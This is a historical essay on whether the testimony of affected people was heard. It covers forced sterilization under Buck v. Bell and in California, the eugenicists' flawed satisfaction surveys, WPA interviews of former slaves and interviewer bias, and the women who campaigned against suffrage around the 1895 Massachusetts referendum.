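Patients could have said whether they wanted this exchange, but a diagnosis of feeblemindedness made their answer irrelevant. Lira and Stern quote a 1928 article in which Popenoe explained that California institutions never asked for the patient's own consent, because an insane or feebleminded person was "legally incompetent." F. O. Butler, the superintendent of the Sonoma State Home in Northern California, said that his staff sometimes obtained patients' consent, though they did not need it. His remark appears in *The Darkest Chapter in the Golden State* (Papazyan, 2019), an undergraduate thesis that quotes many of the California officials' own papers.

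Officials applied the label "feebleminded" far beyond patients who could not understand the question, whose answers it might be defensible to ignore. They worried most about "morons," people with IQ scores of roughly 50 to 79, because such people could pass as normal. When someone scored too high, the staff could point to how the person lived. Lira and Stern describe Fortuna Valencia (a pseudonym, like all their patients' names), a mother of eleven at Pacific Colony, an institution in Southern California. All her children were born while she was married, and she tested as "borderline," above the moron range. The staff decided that she was feebleminded by "any sort of social orientation" and sterilized her.

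Willie Mallory, a mother of twelve from Richmond, Virginia, testified about her examination in 1916. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo 1985) reprints her deposition. A doctor asked her whether there was salt in the bread, whether she could tie her shoes, and whether a picture of a dog showed a dog or a lady. Then he scratched his head and said, "I can't get that woman in." A probation officer told him to write that Mallory was "unable to control her nerves," and officials sent her to Priddy's Colony.

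Once someone had the label, officials could treat an objection as more evidence for it. Pacific Colony's file on a patient called Manuela Morales described her family as "non-cooperative" and lacking the "ability to understand." In 1950 the superintendent complained that the parents of 13-year-old Miguel Hernández "do not seem to acknowledge the boy's limitations." Parents can be wrong about a child's disability, but these officials treated disagreement as a symptom, which is a form of testimonial injustice.

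### Carrie Buck's day in court

Virginia gave its patients a hearing because the Mallory family had sued. In September 1916, police arrested Willie Mallory at home and took her children while her husband, George, was away working at a sawmill. Priddy's Colony sterilized Willie and her daughter Jessie, and kept another daughter, 14-year-old Nannie. The following year, George wrote to Priddy and asked what business Priddy had operating on his wife and daughter without permission. "I am a humanbeen as well as you are," he added. Priddy replied that both women had asked for the operation, and that he would have George arrested if he wrote such a letter again.

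The courts ordered the release of Nannie and the younger children because officials had not followed the required procedures. Willie Mallory also sued Priddy for damages, but she lost after he claimed that she had requested the surgery and would probably have died without it. According to later accounts, the judge still warned Priddy to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed. Priddy continued, but from then on he recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason for each operation. He also lobbied for a law that would protect him.

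Aubrey Strode, a former state senator and a supporter of the Colony, drafted that law, and Virginia passed it in March 1924. It required notice to the patient, appointment of a guardian, a hearing with the patient present, and a right of appeal. As written, the law met Rawls's requirement of a fair hearing.

At Buck's hearing before the Colony's board that September, Strode asked whether she had anything to say on her own behalf. "No sir, I have not," she answered, "it is up to my people." It isn't clear whom she meant. Her mother was a patient in the same institution, her foster parents had sent her there, and the board had just assigned her a guardian. Lombardo concludes that the officials had deceived her into believing that someone would protect her rights. In any case, her answer was neither consent nor a judgment about sterilization, and it does not show that she understood what the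 surgeons were going to do.

Buck's guardian, Robert Shelton, received a fee for representing patients. For at least ten years he was the only guardian the Colony used, and he sometimes represented 25 people at one session. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* describes how Shelton appealed the sterilization order at the request of Priddy, who wanted a court to approve the law before he operated on anyone. Shelton hired Irving Whitehead, Strode's friend since boyhood, to argue Buck's side. As a member of the Colony's board, Whitehead had approved the sterilization of more than two dozen women, and the Colony had opened a building named after him two months before Buck arrived.

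At the trial in November 1924, Strode presented local witnesses, doctors and eugenicists. Whitehead called nobody to dispute them. In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Dr. A.S. Priddy from Hearing on Appeal*, Priddy estimates that he has observed four to five thousand patients. The New York eugenicist Harry Laughlin analyzed Buck's heredity without ever meeting her. In his deposition, reprinted in The New Atlantis (2013), he begins by "granting the truth" of facts that Priddy had supplied. In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Virginia Landis from Hearing on Appeal*, a schoolteacher says she knows nothing about Buck. Strode instead asked her about a boy who was supposedly related to Buck, and she said she considered him "a dull child, but a normal child." By Lombardo's count, seven of the eleven witnesses had either never met Buck or would not give an opinion about her mind.

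Whitehead could have refuted much of the case with ordinary records. Buck had reached the sixth grade, and one of her last teachers had written "very good" beside her conduct and lessons. The charge of immorality rested mainly on her having a baby while unmarried. More than fifty years later, Buck told interviewers that she had become pregnant when her foster mother's nephew raped her. No witness had mentioned the rape, and her foster parents, who had petitioned to have her committed, had strong reason to keep it quiet. But a careful lawyer would have suspected something at the time, since a social worker testified that the foster father wanted her sent away because she was pregnant.

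In December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had upheld the law, Whitehead and Strode went together to the Colony's board and reported that the case was "in admirable shape" for the United States Supreme Court. The Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one in May 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Buck's daughter, Vivian, whom a witness had called "not quite normal" when she was seven months old. Vivian later made her school's honor roll and died at eight. The Colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilized Buck on October 19, 1927.

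Buck could have challenged the description of her life to which Laughlin applied the theory that feeblemindedness was hereditary. She could not have told the court whether the theory was true. That was a question for scientists, many of whom doubted it, but Whitehead did not mention their doubts until he had lost and asked for a rehearing. Lombardo thinks an honest defense might have saved Buck and overturned the law.

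A defense that Buck was normal would still have been incomplete, because it would not have helped patients who did have an intellectual disability. Lombardo says he does not approve of operating on those patients either. They too could have testified about what they wanted and what the surgery did to them, even if they could not pass an intelligence test.

### Why California asked relatives to sign

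California's patients got no hearing at all. State law provided no appeal and did not require consent from patients or their families, but superintendents usually asked a relative to sign a consent form. In a paper that Papazyan quotes, the Human Betterment Foundation explained that the main purpose was "avoiding the possibility of litigation."

Supporters then used the signatures as evidence that families approved. A letter to the editor in Time's *State Sterilization* called nearly all sterilization "virtually voluntary," on the grounds that the closest relatives consented and often suggested it. A 1927 New Zealand parliamentary paper from the National Library of New Zealand cites Butler for the claim that relatives appreciated the operation once someone explained it to them.

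Relatives had a strong reason to sign the consent form, whatever they thought of the operation. According to the foundation's paper, the homes for the feebleminded did not let anyone out unsterilized, "even for a short vacation." If the family refused, the institution could keep the patient indefinitely. A mother who signed may have approved of sterilization, or she may simply have wanted her daughter back, so her signature was about as informative as a slave's praise for his master. A refusal was much better evidence of what a family thought, because it risked the patient's freedom.

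The foundation estimated that about a quarter of California's operations went ahead without a relative's consent. It said most of these patients had no living relatives the staff could reach, and that the staff probably overrode an objection in fewer than one case in ten. The state had sterilized about 6,000 people by 1929, so even a rate of 5 percent would mean about 300 overridden objections.

### Families who objected

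Lira and Stern examined 2,006 requests that Pacific Colony sent to the state government between the late 1920s and 1951 for permission to sterilize patients. The patients' average age was 18, and the youngest was nine. About 23 percent had Spanish surnames, and the overwhelming majority of these were of Mexican origin. People of Mexican origin never exceeded 6.5 percent of the state's population in the censuses of the period. Part of this gap arose because officials sent a disproportionate number of Mexican American youths to the institution.

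Mexican American parents were among the most active opponents of the operations. They objected on religious grounds and because they thought the decision belonged to the family. In 1936 the staff at Pacific Colony voted to sterilize a 16-year-old whom Lira and Stern call Minelva Orozco, whose history included poverty and rape. Her parents refused to sign and enlisted a spiritual adviser and the Mexican consul in Los Angeles, who assured her mother that nobody could operate without her permission. The consul was wrong about the law, but the parents' resistance seems to have delayed the operation for more than three years. In February 1940, just after Minelva had escaped, the superintendent asked the state to overrule them, and it did so four days later. The surviving records do not show whether the Colony carried out the operation.

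The parents of Miguel Hernández also went to the consul and wrote to Governor Earl Warren, whose office had the case reviewed. The superintendent himself wrote the report, defending both the boy's confinement and his sterilization. Stern told a later California hearing that the Department of Institutions, which had the final say over operations, had also supported eugenics and sterilization.

These objections survive mainly because officials had to explain them to their superiors, so the files are poor evidence of how many families objected. A parent who argued with a nurse and then gave in would appear only as a signature. The files contain even less from the patients. Minelva's parents' views are on record, for example, but the best evidence of her own views is that she kept running away.

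A few people went to court. In November 1930 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Concepcion Ruiz, a 16-year-old schoolgirl, was suing eleven county and state officials for $150,000. According to Papazyan's account of the article, she said that the Sonoma State Home had sterilized her over her protests on the order of a juvenile court judge, and that the judge had never told her why she was under arrest or that she could have a lawyer. Although she objected publicly at the height of the program, her objection seems to have left almost no trace, and Papazyan could not find out how the case ended.

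In 1939 Sara Rosas Garcia, a widow with nine children, tried to stop Pacific Colony from sterilizing her eldest, 19-year-old Andrea. Her lawyer, David Marcus, who worked without a fee, argued that the operation was against Andrea's wishes and that the law gave her no way to contest it. In *Garcia v. State Dept. of Institutions* (1939), two of the three California Court of Appeal judges rejected the petition, explaining in a single sentence that it did not state enough facts to justify stopping the operation. The third, Judge White, wrote that letting officials sterilize people without notice, a hearing or access to the courts "partakes of the essence of slavery." Pacific Colony sterilized Andrea in 1941.

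White objected to the lack of notice and a hearing, not to sterilization itself. Virginia had given Carrie Buck both, but her case showed that they do little to protect a patient when the institution chooses her guardian and lawyer. Garcia's case may still have had an effect, since the University of Vermont credits it with contributing to California's decision to amend its law in 1951.

The threat of a lawsuit often prevented a sterilization more effectively than an actual suit. According to the foundation's paper, some institutions would "discharge a few patients unsterilized" when a compulsory operation might provoke a suit and endanger the law. Butler told a conference in 1925 that his staff had perhaps operated on fewer people for a time after courts in other states struck down sterilization laws, but that the rulings had not changed his views. Superintendents therefore paid close attention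 to families, but mainly to judge whether they might sue. If two families raised the same objection, the one that could afford a lawyer might be the only one to get its child home unsterilized.

### People who asked for the operation

Some people did want to be sterilized. According to the New Zealand paper, Butler said that some came to the institution only for the operation and then went home. Such claims by officials need checking, since Priddy said the same of Willie Mallory, who sued him. Historians have found better evidence in North Carolina's records. The state's Eugenics Board approved roughly 7,600 sterilizations between 1929 and 1974, and the historian Johanna Schoen found that women had sought the operation themselves in about 6 percent of the state's cases. Many doctors refused to sterilize healthy women who wanted no more children, and poor women often could not get reliable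 contraception. Some of them could get the surgery only through the Eugenics Board, even if it meant accepting a humiliating diagnosis.

The eugenicists' own survey of former patients also found many who said they were satisfied. A reformer who listened only to people who objected would have missed these women and might have taken away their only option. Their requests were a good reason to offer sterilization to anyone who wanted it, but not to impose it on Andrea Garcia, who didn't want it.

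### Survivors' testimony, decades later

Many patients could not object even afterward, because nobody had told them what the surgeons had done. Doctors told Carrie Buck's sister Doris that she was having her appendix removed, and she spent years trying to have children before she learned the truth in old age. Former patients of the Virginia Colony brought a class action over this kind of concealment. The state settled in 1985 and agreed to pay for a publicity campaign and a confidential hotline for people who wondered whether they were sterile, but it did not agree to contact the patients whose names it knew.

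In 2011, a task force appointed by North Carolina's governor held a public hearing on compensation and asked survivors to speak. Officials now listened to Elaine Riddick, whose story closely resembled Carrie Buck's. She had become pregnant by rape at 13. In 1968, when she was 14, doctors sterilized her just after she gave birth. Her grandmother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X. Riddick told the task force that she had never been feebleminded.

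In 2013 North Carolina became the first state to fund compensation for sterilization, setting aside $10 million. It eventually paid about 220 people roughly $45,000 each. The state rejected many other applicants because county officials or local doctors had arranged their operations without going through the Eugenics Board. These applicants had undergone the same surgery but lacked the right paperwork, and the state again gave its own records more weight than patients' accounts of what had happened to them.

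Virginia followed in 2015 with $25,000 for each survivor. California did not offer compensation until 2021, although its governor had apologized in 2003. Lira and Stern point out that California, unlike other states, had never had an organized group of victims demanding recognition. Its program paid $35,000 to each successful applicant and stopped taking new applications at the end of 2023. It also covered women sterilized in state prisons after California repealed its eugenics law in 1979. Prison doctors sterilized about 150 women without proper authorization between 2006 and 2010. Most of the 20,000 people sterilized under the old law had died before the program began.

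Under a eugenics law that lasted from 1948 to 1996, Japan sterilized about 25,000 people, some 16,500 of them without their consent. Government guidance allowed doctors to restrain or deceive patients who resisted. When survivors sued, the government argued that they had missed a 20-year deadline. On July 3, 2024, Japan's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the law had been unconstitutional and that it would be gravely unjust to let the government rely on the deadline. Parliament then passed a law granting each survivor 15 million yen, about $100,000. It took effect in January 2025, and survivors have until January 2030 to apply.

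## Two sets of interviews in which affected people said they were content

In the 1920s, Popenoe and E. S. Gosney, who founded the Human Betterment Foundation, surveyed sterilized Californians about the operation, and most reported no regret. In the 1930s, federal employees interviewed more than 2,000 former slaves, many of whom remembered kind masters and plenty of food. Someone who only counted the answers could conclude that compulsory sterilization was popular and that most slaves had been satisfied, and people have drawn both conclusions.

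### The eugenicists' survey

Gosney and Popenoe (1929), in *Sterilization for human betterment*, summarized the results of 6,000 sterilizations in California since 1909. They also produced 18 papers, including one on patients' attitudes and another on relatives' attitudes. Leon Whitney, who had been executive secretary of the American Eugenics Society, retold their findings for general readers in *The Case for Sterilization* (1934). He wrote that they used both questionnaires and interviews, and that people who had chosen the operation were satisfied and even grateful. He also reported that of 173 people sterilized under compulsion, one-seventh, or about 25, regretted it, and the rest were "either well pleased or not dissatisfied."

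A person in that last category, "not dissatisfied", may be glad, may have given up being angry, or may just want the interview to end. Whitney still introduced the figures by saying that Gosney and Popenoe had found practically no dissatisfaction.

The 173 were fewer than 3 percent of the 6,000. Whitney describes them all as psychiatric cases, so the figure apparently leaves out patients labeled feebleminded, the eugenicists' main concern. Some sterilized people could not have answered, because nobody had told them about the operation. To answer, a person also had to receive the questionnaire, be able to read it, and be willing to send it back.

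Patients who could answer had reason to be careful. In the 1920s, about 900 of the Sonoma State Home's 2,210 patients were living outside on probation. If a group of sterilization advocates contacted them, they might well have assumed that the superintendent would see their replies.

The survey was more useful on narrower questions. Of 109 women whom Gosney and Popenoe asked about their sexual satisfaction, 78 noticed no change, 22 an improvement and 9 a decrease. The women knew this better than anyone else, and their answers counted against a common fear that the operation would end a person's sex life. But a woman who reported no change could still wish she could have children.

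### How Whitney used it

Whitney considered patients' opinions at least as important as whether the surgery prevented pregnancy, but he also gave reasons for ignoring unwelcome ones. When families had a feebleminded or insane relative sterilized privately, he thought it "useless to ask" the patient about it and relied on the family's relief instead. He warned that feebleminded people would agree to almost anything and sign any paper, and that others could get them to say either that the operation had helped them a great deal or that they had been badly treated.

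If that was true, the patients' praise was no more reliable than their complaints, and their signatures on consent forms were weak evidence of consent. In practice, the argument protected the eugenicists. They were asking the questions, so a suggestible patient would have told them that the operation had helped. Whitney had also already given a reason to dismiss any complaints that a critic later collected from the same patients.

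Whitney also discouraged readers from imagining themselves in the patient's place, something Rawls would have required of a competent judge. Whitney called this reaction "often grossly imaginary" and said that people who had it didn't understand what sterilization was. A reader who followed all this advice would have had little evidence left except what eugenicists and relatives said.

Whitney reacted very differently to the case of a young woman whose surgeon told her, after removing her appendix, that he had also tied her tubes and that she would never have to worry about babies. Whitney thought this so outrageous that it hardly needed comment. Doctors had done nearly the same to Carrie Buck's sister Doris, without even telling her. Whitney took it for granted, without relying on a survey of patients' satisfaction, that a private patient should decide for herself.

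Some of his factual claims also needed checking with patients. He assured readers that a vasectomy need not hurt, because the surgeon could use gas or a local anesthetic. Charlie Follett was 82 when he described his sterilization at Sonoma in the Center for Genetics and Society's *California's Dark Legacy of Forced Sterilizations*. He said that even after an injection to deaden the nerves, it felt as if "they were pulling my whole insides out." The doctors did not explain what they were doing, and Follett knew only because other boys had told him how much it hurt. His account alone cannot establish how often the anesthetic failed, but the boys' warnings suggest that he was not the only one.

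Patients' actions were evidence too, as slaves' escapes had been. In a 1932 account, republished by the disability magazine Ragged Edge, a patient in an Oklahoma asylum described how the state's new sterilization law had frightened the men on his ward. One man, whom the staff had considered harmless, became so worried that he escaped. The writer made fun of him and said the man would probably have stayed if not for the law.

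### Asking former patients again

In the early 1960s, the anthropologist Robert Edgerton and the sociologist Georges Sabagh studied former patients of Pacific State Hospital, formerly Pacific Colony, including how they felt about having been sterilized. *Sexual Sterilization of the Mentally Retarded* (Wallace, 1984) summarizes Edgerton's 1967 book, which followed the pair's 1962 article. Edgerton reported that former patients tried very hard to pass as normal and saw the operation as a permanent mark of "reduced or degraded status." Wallace also cites Philip Roos, who had directed a national association for people with intellectual disabilities. Roos wrote in 1975 that, contrary to earlier assumptions, people with intellectual disabilities generally did not accept sterilization gladly and often saw it as a punishment.

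Both Edgerton and Sabagh had positions at the hospital, so former patients had some reason to tell them that the operation had been fine. That makes the shame the patients described more believable. The earlier survey may have missed this shame because people who are hiding that they once lived in an institution are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about what happened there.

### Satisfaction with and without a choice

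In a 1979 British survey of 485 sterilized women, 24 (about 5 percent) regretted the operation, compared with 14 percent of Gosney and Popenoe's compulsory cases. The gap does not measure the effect of compulsion, because the two groups lived in different countries half a century apart and the Californians were psychiatric patients.

A more basic problem with comparing satisfaction rates is that most people who would hate being sterilized refuse it when it is voluntary, so a survey of sterilized people never includes them. The 5 percent are women who mistakenly thought they wanted the operation or who changed their minds. Compulsion removes this filter, so one would expect much more regret. If only one in seven compulsory patients really regretted it, many of the others may have been indifferent, perhaps because they were older or already had children. Or many of them may not have told Gosney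 and Popenoe what they thought. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

It was also hard to tell who had chosen the operation. Lake Tahoe News' *When California sterilized 20000 citizens* (2016) describes a 25-year-old called Timothy, whom officials had placed in a state hospital in Stockton because of his sexual encounters with other men and a psychiatric diagnosis. He consented to sterilization in about 1935, perhaps because he knew it might get him out. If he later said he was satisfied, he might have been comparing the operation with staying in the hospital. That answer would have been honest, and consenting would even have been sensible, but neither would have meant that he wanted to be sterile.

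People also have a motive to accept an operation that they cannot undo. Whitney almost admitted this when he described how Indiana prisons recruited volunteers. The prison doctor or the warden would suggest the operation to a prisoner, then call in another prisoner who had already had it, and that prisoner would talk him into it. "If you or I had had ourselves sterilized," Whitney wrote, "we might be ardent advocates." He meant this as a point in favor of the operation, but it is also a good reason to doubt praise from people who have had it.

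Still, a satisfied patient is not necessarily frightened or self-deceived. In *Sterilization of Mentally Retarded Persons* (1986), Scott argued that reforms meant to prevent forced sterilization had made it too difficult for people with intellectual disabilities to choose the operation. Those who can refuse it without losing anything else are best able to say whether they want it.

### Former slaves in the 1930s

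Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a program that gave work to unemployed writers during the Great Depression, sent employees to interview former slaves. For decades, hardly any historians used the interviews. In 1939 one historian wrote that nobody knew what it was like to be a slave, because the slaves "never told."

The formerly enslaved people in the WPA interviews testified under poor conditions. Mississippi History Now's *WPA Slave Narratives* puts their average age at 85. All of them had been free for some seventy years, and most had known slavery only as children or teenagers. A child may not have done the hardest work or understood the worst of what happened to adults.

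Nearly all the interviewers were white Southerners, and few had adequate training. According to the Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, some came from families that had owned slaves. They rarely recorded the interviews, so they reconstructed most transcripts from notes or memory, often in an exaggerated dialect. Some project staff then revised or censored the text. Mississippi officials did not send some of the harshest accounts to Washington, and researchers found thousands of pages in the state archives in the 1970s.

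Many of the former slaves still depended on white people. Elizabeth Finley of Gulfport, Mississippi, was 88, had a broken wrist that would not heal, and relied on white neighbors for food. She told her interviewer that her owners had given the slaves plenty to eat and wear but had also beaten them a lot. Other former slaves hoped the interviewer could get them a government pension. Liza McGhee, 90, was afraid that white people were planning to enslave her again, and said she did not want to say anything that would get her "in bondage again."

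One former slave told an interviewer that many old slaves "closes the door before they tell the truth." He said they described how kind their masters had been when the door was open. Douglass had explained slaves' praise of their masters in much the same way, and the habit persisted after seventy years of legal freedom.

Hunger affected the answers as well. Jerry Cook, also of Gulfport, was 84 and disabled, and had lost his savings when the banks failed. He preferred freedom, but he remembered having enough to eat as a slave and said that his life was harder now. There is no reason to think he was lying, but he was comparing a childhood in slavery with an old age in the Depression. Someone who recorded only that he had been better fed as a slave would have left out his preference for freedom.

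The interviewees did not all agree, even when speaking to white people. One Mississippian said he wished he were still a slave. Another, Charlie Moses, said he hated his former master and found it hard to forgive him. Moses had little to gain by saying this to a white government employee.

### Comparing Black and white interviewers

Some of the interviewers were Black, so historians can examine how much the answers depended on the interviewer's race. For a book published in 1979, the historian Paul Escott read all 2,358 interviews and classified each by hand on 81 points. According to the Library of Congress, his comparison also drew on earlier interviews by Fisk University, a historically Black institution. Of those who spoke to white interviewers, 72 percent rated their food as good, compared with 46 percent of those who spoke to Black interviewers. The share who expressed unfavorable attitudes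 toward their former masters was 26 percent with white interviewers and 39 percent with Black interviewers.

The gap was twice as large for food as for masters, although one might expect people to be franker about facts than about feelings. Complaining of hunger meant accusing the owner. Another researcher, Herman Lantz, found no sign that the interviewer's race affected answers about family relationships overall. Former slaves seem to have been most careful about facts that could offend a white listener.

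Escott's figures do not show what the former slaves would have said to someone they trusted completely. Even with Black interviewers, most did not criticize their masters. Some may have been sincere, but they still lived among white people who might find out what they had said. A Black interviewer could also have encouraged criticism. Because the Fisk interviews were earlier, some of the difference over food might come from how hungry people were when they were interviewed.

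In a Yale undergraduate thesis, *I ain’t tellin’ white folks nuthin*, Kambhampati (2018) used a computer to compare 1,463 of the federal interviews in which the interviewer's race was known. White people had conducted 1,177 of them and Black people 286. Words for whipping came up an average of 1.15 times per interview with a Black interviewer and 0.41 times with a white one. Former slaves also used "beat" and "hurt", and mentioned slave patrols and the Ku Klux Klan, more often with Black interviewers.

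These differences are somewhat smaller than they look, because the transcripts by Black interviewers were longer, averaging 1,020 words against 741. Kambhampati says that the counts of these words allow for length, but they seem to be raw totals, since the unrounded average of about 1.15 mentions per interview, multiplied by 286 interviews, gives exactly 330. Dividing by length reduces the ratio for whipping words from almost three to about two, and the ratio for "beat" and "hurt" from 1.6 to 1.2. Readers of the white interviewers' transcripts still learned less about violence, perhaps because former slaves said more to Black interviewers or because white interviewers wrote less of it down.

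Geography could also have produced the difference. White people did all the usable interviews in North Carolina, while Black people did nearly all of those in Florida. Kambhampati therefore repeated the analysis for Arkansas alone, where both groups had done many interviews and the former slaves had come from all over the South. There the gap in whipping words was much larger, at 2.46 against 0.29. White interviewers in Arkansas also heard proportionally much more about life after slavery, which Kambhampati suggests may have been a way to avoid talking about slavery itself.

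Kambhampati's attempt to measure feelings toward masters failed. The program added up the emotional value of the words around "master," using a dictionary that rated "master" as highly positive and "have" as negative. Even without counting "master," the scores did not differ significantly between interviews conducted by Black and white interviewers. Escott's hand classification is still the better evidence on that question, although he did not test whether his differences could have arisen by chance.

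The project had not matched people with interviewers at random, and neither researcher could fix this. Black interviewers may therefore have met different kinds of people or asked different questions. The sample was also poor, since the project reached less than 2 percent of living former slaves, mostly in cities, although most Black people over 85 lived in rural areas. But the difference appears in two studies with different methods, and several interviewees explained it themselves. Together, this evidence makes a strong case that fear of white listeners was at least part of the cause.

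Despite these problems, people have used the interviews much as Whitney used the sterilization survey. In 1998 the North Carolina branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, challenged a community college course taught by members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. The teachers cited the federal interviews to claim that 70 percent of slaves had been satisfied with their lives.

### What better interviews would have required

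In both sets of interviews, the interviewers or people they worked with had power over those who answered, and everyone could tell which answer was welcome. The 14 percent who told eugenicists that they regretted the operation and the 26 percent who criticized their masters to white interviewers are therefore probably minimum figures for the people interviewed.

Researchers could have done much better even at the time. They could have drawn a random sample from California's paperwork. The historian Alexandra Minna Stern's *Eugenics, sterilization, and historical memory in the United States* describes a dataset that her team built from 19,000 sterilization recommendations. Interviewers with no ties to the institutions could have used such records to find people, including those still inside. They would first have had to make sure that each person knew about the operation. They could then have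 promised that no superintendent would see the answers, and reported how many people they could not find and how many refused to talk.

For the former slaves, the Writers' Project could have hired more Black interviewers and assigned interviewers at random, which would have made any difference in the answers much easier to interpret. Recordings would have prevented interviewers from embellishing the accounts afterward, and every interview could have been sent to an archive outside the Southern states before local officials saw it. None of this would have restored memories from seventy years earlier, and the interviews would have had to start in 1865 to avoid that problem.

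The value of the interviews also depended on the questions. An interviewer could have asked what people ate and who was whipped, then how they had felt about their lives, and then whether anyone should have the right to own another person. Jerry Cook's answers about food and freedom supported different conclusions, which a single satisfaction rate would have hidden. Interviewers needed to ask sterilized patients a similar set of questions, including whether they would have agreed to the operation if they could have gone home without it.

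Even a perfect survey of sterilized patients would have come too late to justify operating on them by force. Suppose six out of seven really were content. If those six would also have agreed beforehand, doctors could have asked every patient and operated only on those who said yes. Compulsion made a difference only for people who would have refused, and a survey that combined their answers with everyone else's could make their objections look unimportant.

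## Women who campaigned against votes for women

Women founded the Massachusetts Association Opposed to the Further Extension of Suffrage to Women in May 1895 and kept campaigning for 25 years. By 1915, the association had nearly 37,000 members, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society. Slaves praised their masters to strangers because a complaint could get them sold, but these women organized by choice, and fear of punishment could not explain their opposition. Anyone who wanted to know what women thought about voting had to take their views into account.

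### Who the opponents were

The association grew out of a committee of 13 women that first met in a Boston brownstone in 1882. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* places them in the city's old upper class, married to legislators, professors, doctors, lawyers and businessmen. They wrote petitions, which male legislators read aloud. The husband of one member, Annie Crocker, was a state senator, and he told the women that without their petitions they would "wake up one fine morning" and find that the legislature had let women vote in city and town elections.

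Campaigning in public was awkward for women who thought women did not belong in politics. Until about 1902 they mostly hired men to speak for them at legislative hearings. When they began to appear in person, Kate Gannett Wells, one of the founders, told a committee that women like her were busy with their homes and charities and had never wished to come before the public.

The association later recruited more widely, and in 1913 Boston newspapers reported that Black women had formed an anti-suffrage group. The National Park Service explains that some Black women agreed that men and women had separate spheres, while others opposed suffrage because they expected white officials to keep them from voting anyway. In 1911 Josephine Jewell Dodge, who had promoted day nurseries for the children of working mothers, founded the National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage at her house in New York.

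British opponents had gone public earlier, in June 1889, when a leading monthly, *The Nineteenth Century*, printed "An Appeal against Female Suffrage" signed by 104 women. The novelist Mary Ward, who published as Mrs Humphry Ward, helped to write it. Many signers were the wives of famous men, but one was Beatrice Potter, a young social researcher who later became famous as Beatrice Webb. Ward later led the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League, which was founded in 1908 and merged with a men's league two years later. She supported women's education and had helped to set up Somerville, one of Oxford's first women's colleges.

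### The case against the vote

Many opponents argued that women had more influence without the vote. Clara Leonard, who sat on a state charity board in Massachusetts, argued in 1884 that a woman who belonged to no party could take a request to legislators of any party, and nobody could accuse her of wanting office. If she became a voter, politicians would treat her as one more partisan. Women who had spent years running charities and lobbying for them had experience of this, so their testimony deserved weight. But they knew mainly about their own influence, and a mill worker could not lobby legislators over dinner as a senator's wife could.

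Opponents also described voting as a burden that most women had not asked for. Giving some women the vote did affect the rest. A woman who did not want to vote could stay at home, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill had written in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that it benefits people to "take off their fetters, even if they do not desire to walk." But once other women could vote, a conscientious opponent would have to vote as well or let them outvote her. She might also lose legal privileges. The Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) describes a newspaper writer who listed several. For example, the law excused a wife who committed a misdemeanor in her husband's presence, because it presumed he had forced her.

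So opponents had a stake, but they stood to lose some standing and a few free hours, while women who wanted the vote had no say over laws that governed their property, wages and children.

Lyman Abbott, a minister and magazine editor, set out a third argument in *Why Women do Not Wish the Suffrage* (1903). He reasoned that government exists mainly to protect people and property, and that it does so by force. A vote is therefore an order that someone has to enforce, rather than just an opinion. Men serve as the police and soldiers, so women who voted would be giving orders for men to carry out. Abbott asked readers to suppose that the women of New York City voted for prohibition and the men voted against it. He doubted that the men would take up arms to enforce a law they had opposed.

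Henry Blackwell, a Massachusetts suffragist, had already answered this argument in *Objections to Woman Suffrage Answered* (1896). He wrote that half of the men who voted were not strong enough to enforce the law, and that men over 45 were exempt from military service. Abbott's argument would therefore have disqualified many men, including Abbott, who was 67. Blackwell also quoted his late wife, the suffrage leader Lucy Stone, who said that a woman risks her life for her country every time a soldier is born.

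The British Appeal supported women's votes for school boards and for the local boards that ran poor relief, but not for Parliament, because Parliament dealt with the army, the navy, finance and foreign affairs. This argument was more plausible than Abbott's because it matched the vote to the kind of work women already did. But Parliament also made the laws on marriage, child custody and factory work, which affected women at least as much as school boards did.

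Fear of other women often lay behind these arguments. Upper-class opponents in Massachusetts worried that working-class, immigrant and Black women would have as much say as they did. Suffragists appealed to similar fears. Blackwell's leaflet assured readers that white women in the South outnumbered Black men and women combined, so women's votes would enlarge white majorities. The leaders on both sides therefore could not be relied on to speak for the women with the least power.

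### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

Massachusetts women had been able to vote for school committees since 1879. In an advisory vote on November 5, 1895, the legislature asked everyone who had that right, men and women, "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" This was a rare attempt to ask the affected people directly, and officials counted the women's ballots separately.

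| | Qualified to vote | Yes | No | "Yes" among those who voted | "Yes" among those qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 560,802 | 86,970 | 186,976 | 32% | 16% |
| Women | about 575,000 | 22,204 | 861 | 96% | 4% |
| Both | about 1,136,000 | 109,174 | 187,837 | 37% | 10% |

Accounts of the result differ because some writers include the women's ballots and others do not. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* gives the combined result, 37 percent in favor, while the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Campaigning against Suffrage* gives 32 percent for men alone. The separate counts of men's and women's ballots add up exactly to Ballotpedia's totals.

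Nobody knew exactly how many women were qualified to vote. Primary Research's *Woman Suffrage in Massachusetts* puts the number at 600,000. Opponents said at least 575,000, which is close to the number of literate women over twenty that Blackwell took from the 1885 census. About 173,000 of those women had been born abroad, and some of them would not have been citizens. Even if none of them had qualified, the share of qualified women who voted "yes" would still have been under 6 percent.

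The views of the other 96 percent matter much more. Support for suffrage among women could have been anywhere from 4 percent, if every woman who stayed away opposed it, to more than 99 percent, if all of them favored it. To narrow that range, one has to know why they stayed away.

One reason is that opponents of suffrage told women to stay away, including in their newsletter, *The Remonstrance*. Their leaders declared beforehand that women's silence at the polls would mean "not … consent, but opposition or indifference." The 861 "no" votes are therefore almost no evidence of how many women were opposed. Abstention suited the opponents' principles and spared them the embarrassment of registering to vote when they believed women should not. It was also good strategy, because to win the women's count they would have needed to persuade about 21,000 more women to register and vote "no." By staying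 at home, they could count more than half a million women as opposed or indifferent without persuading any. Some of their supporters ignored the advice, and a newspaper reported that a few women in Concord had registered just to vote against the proposal.

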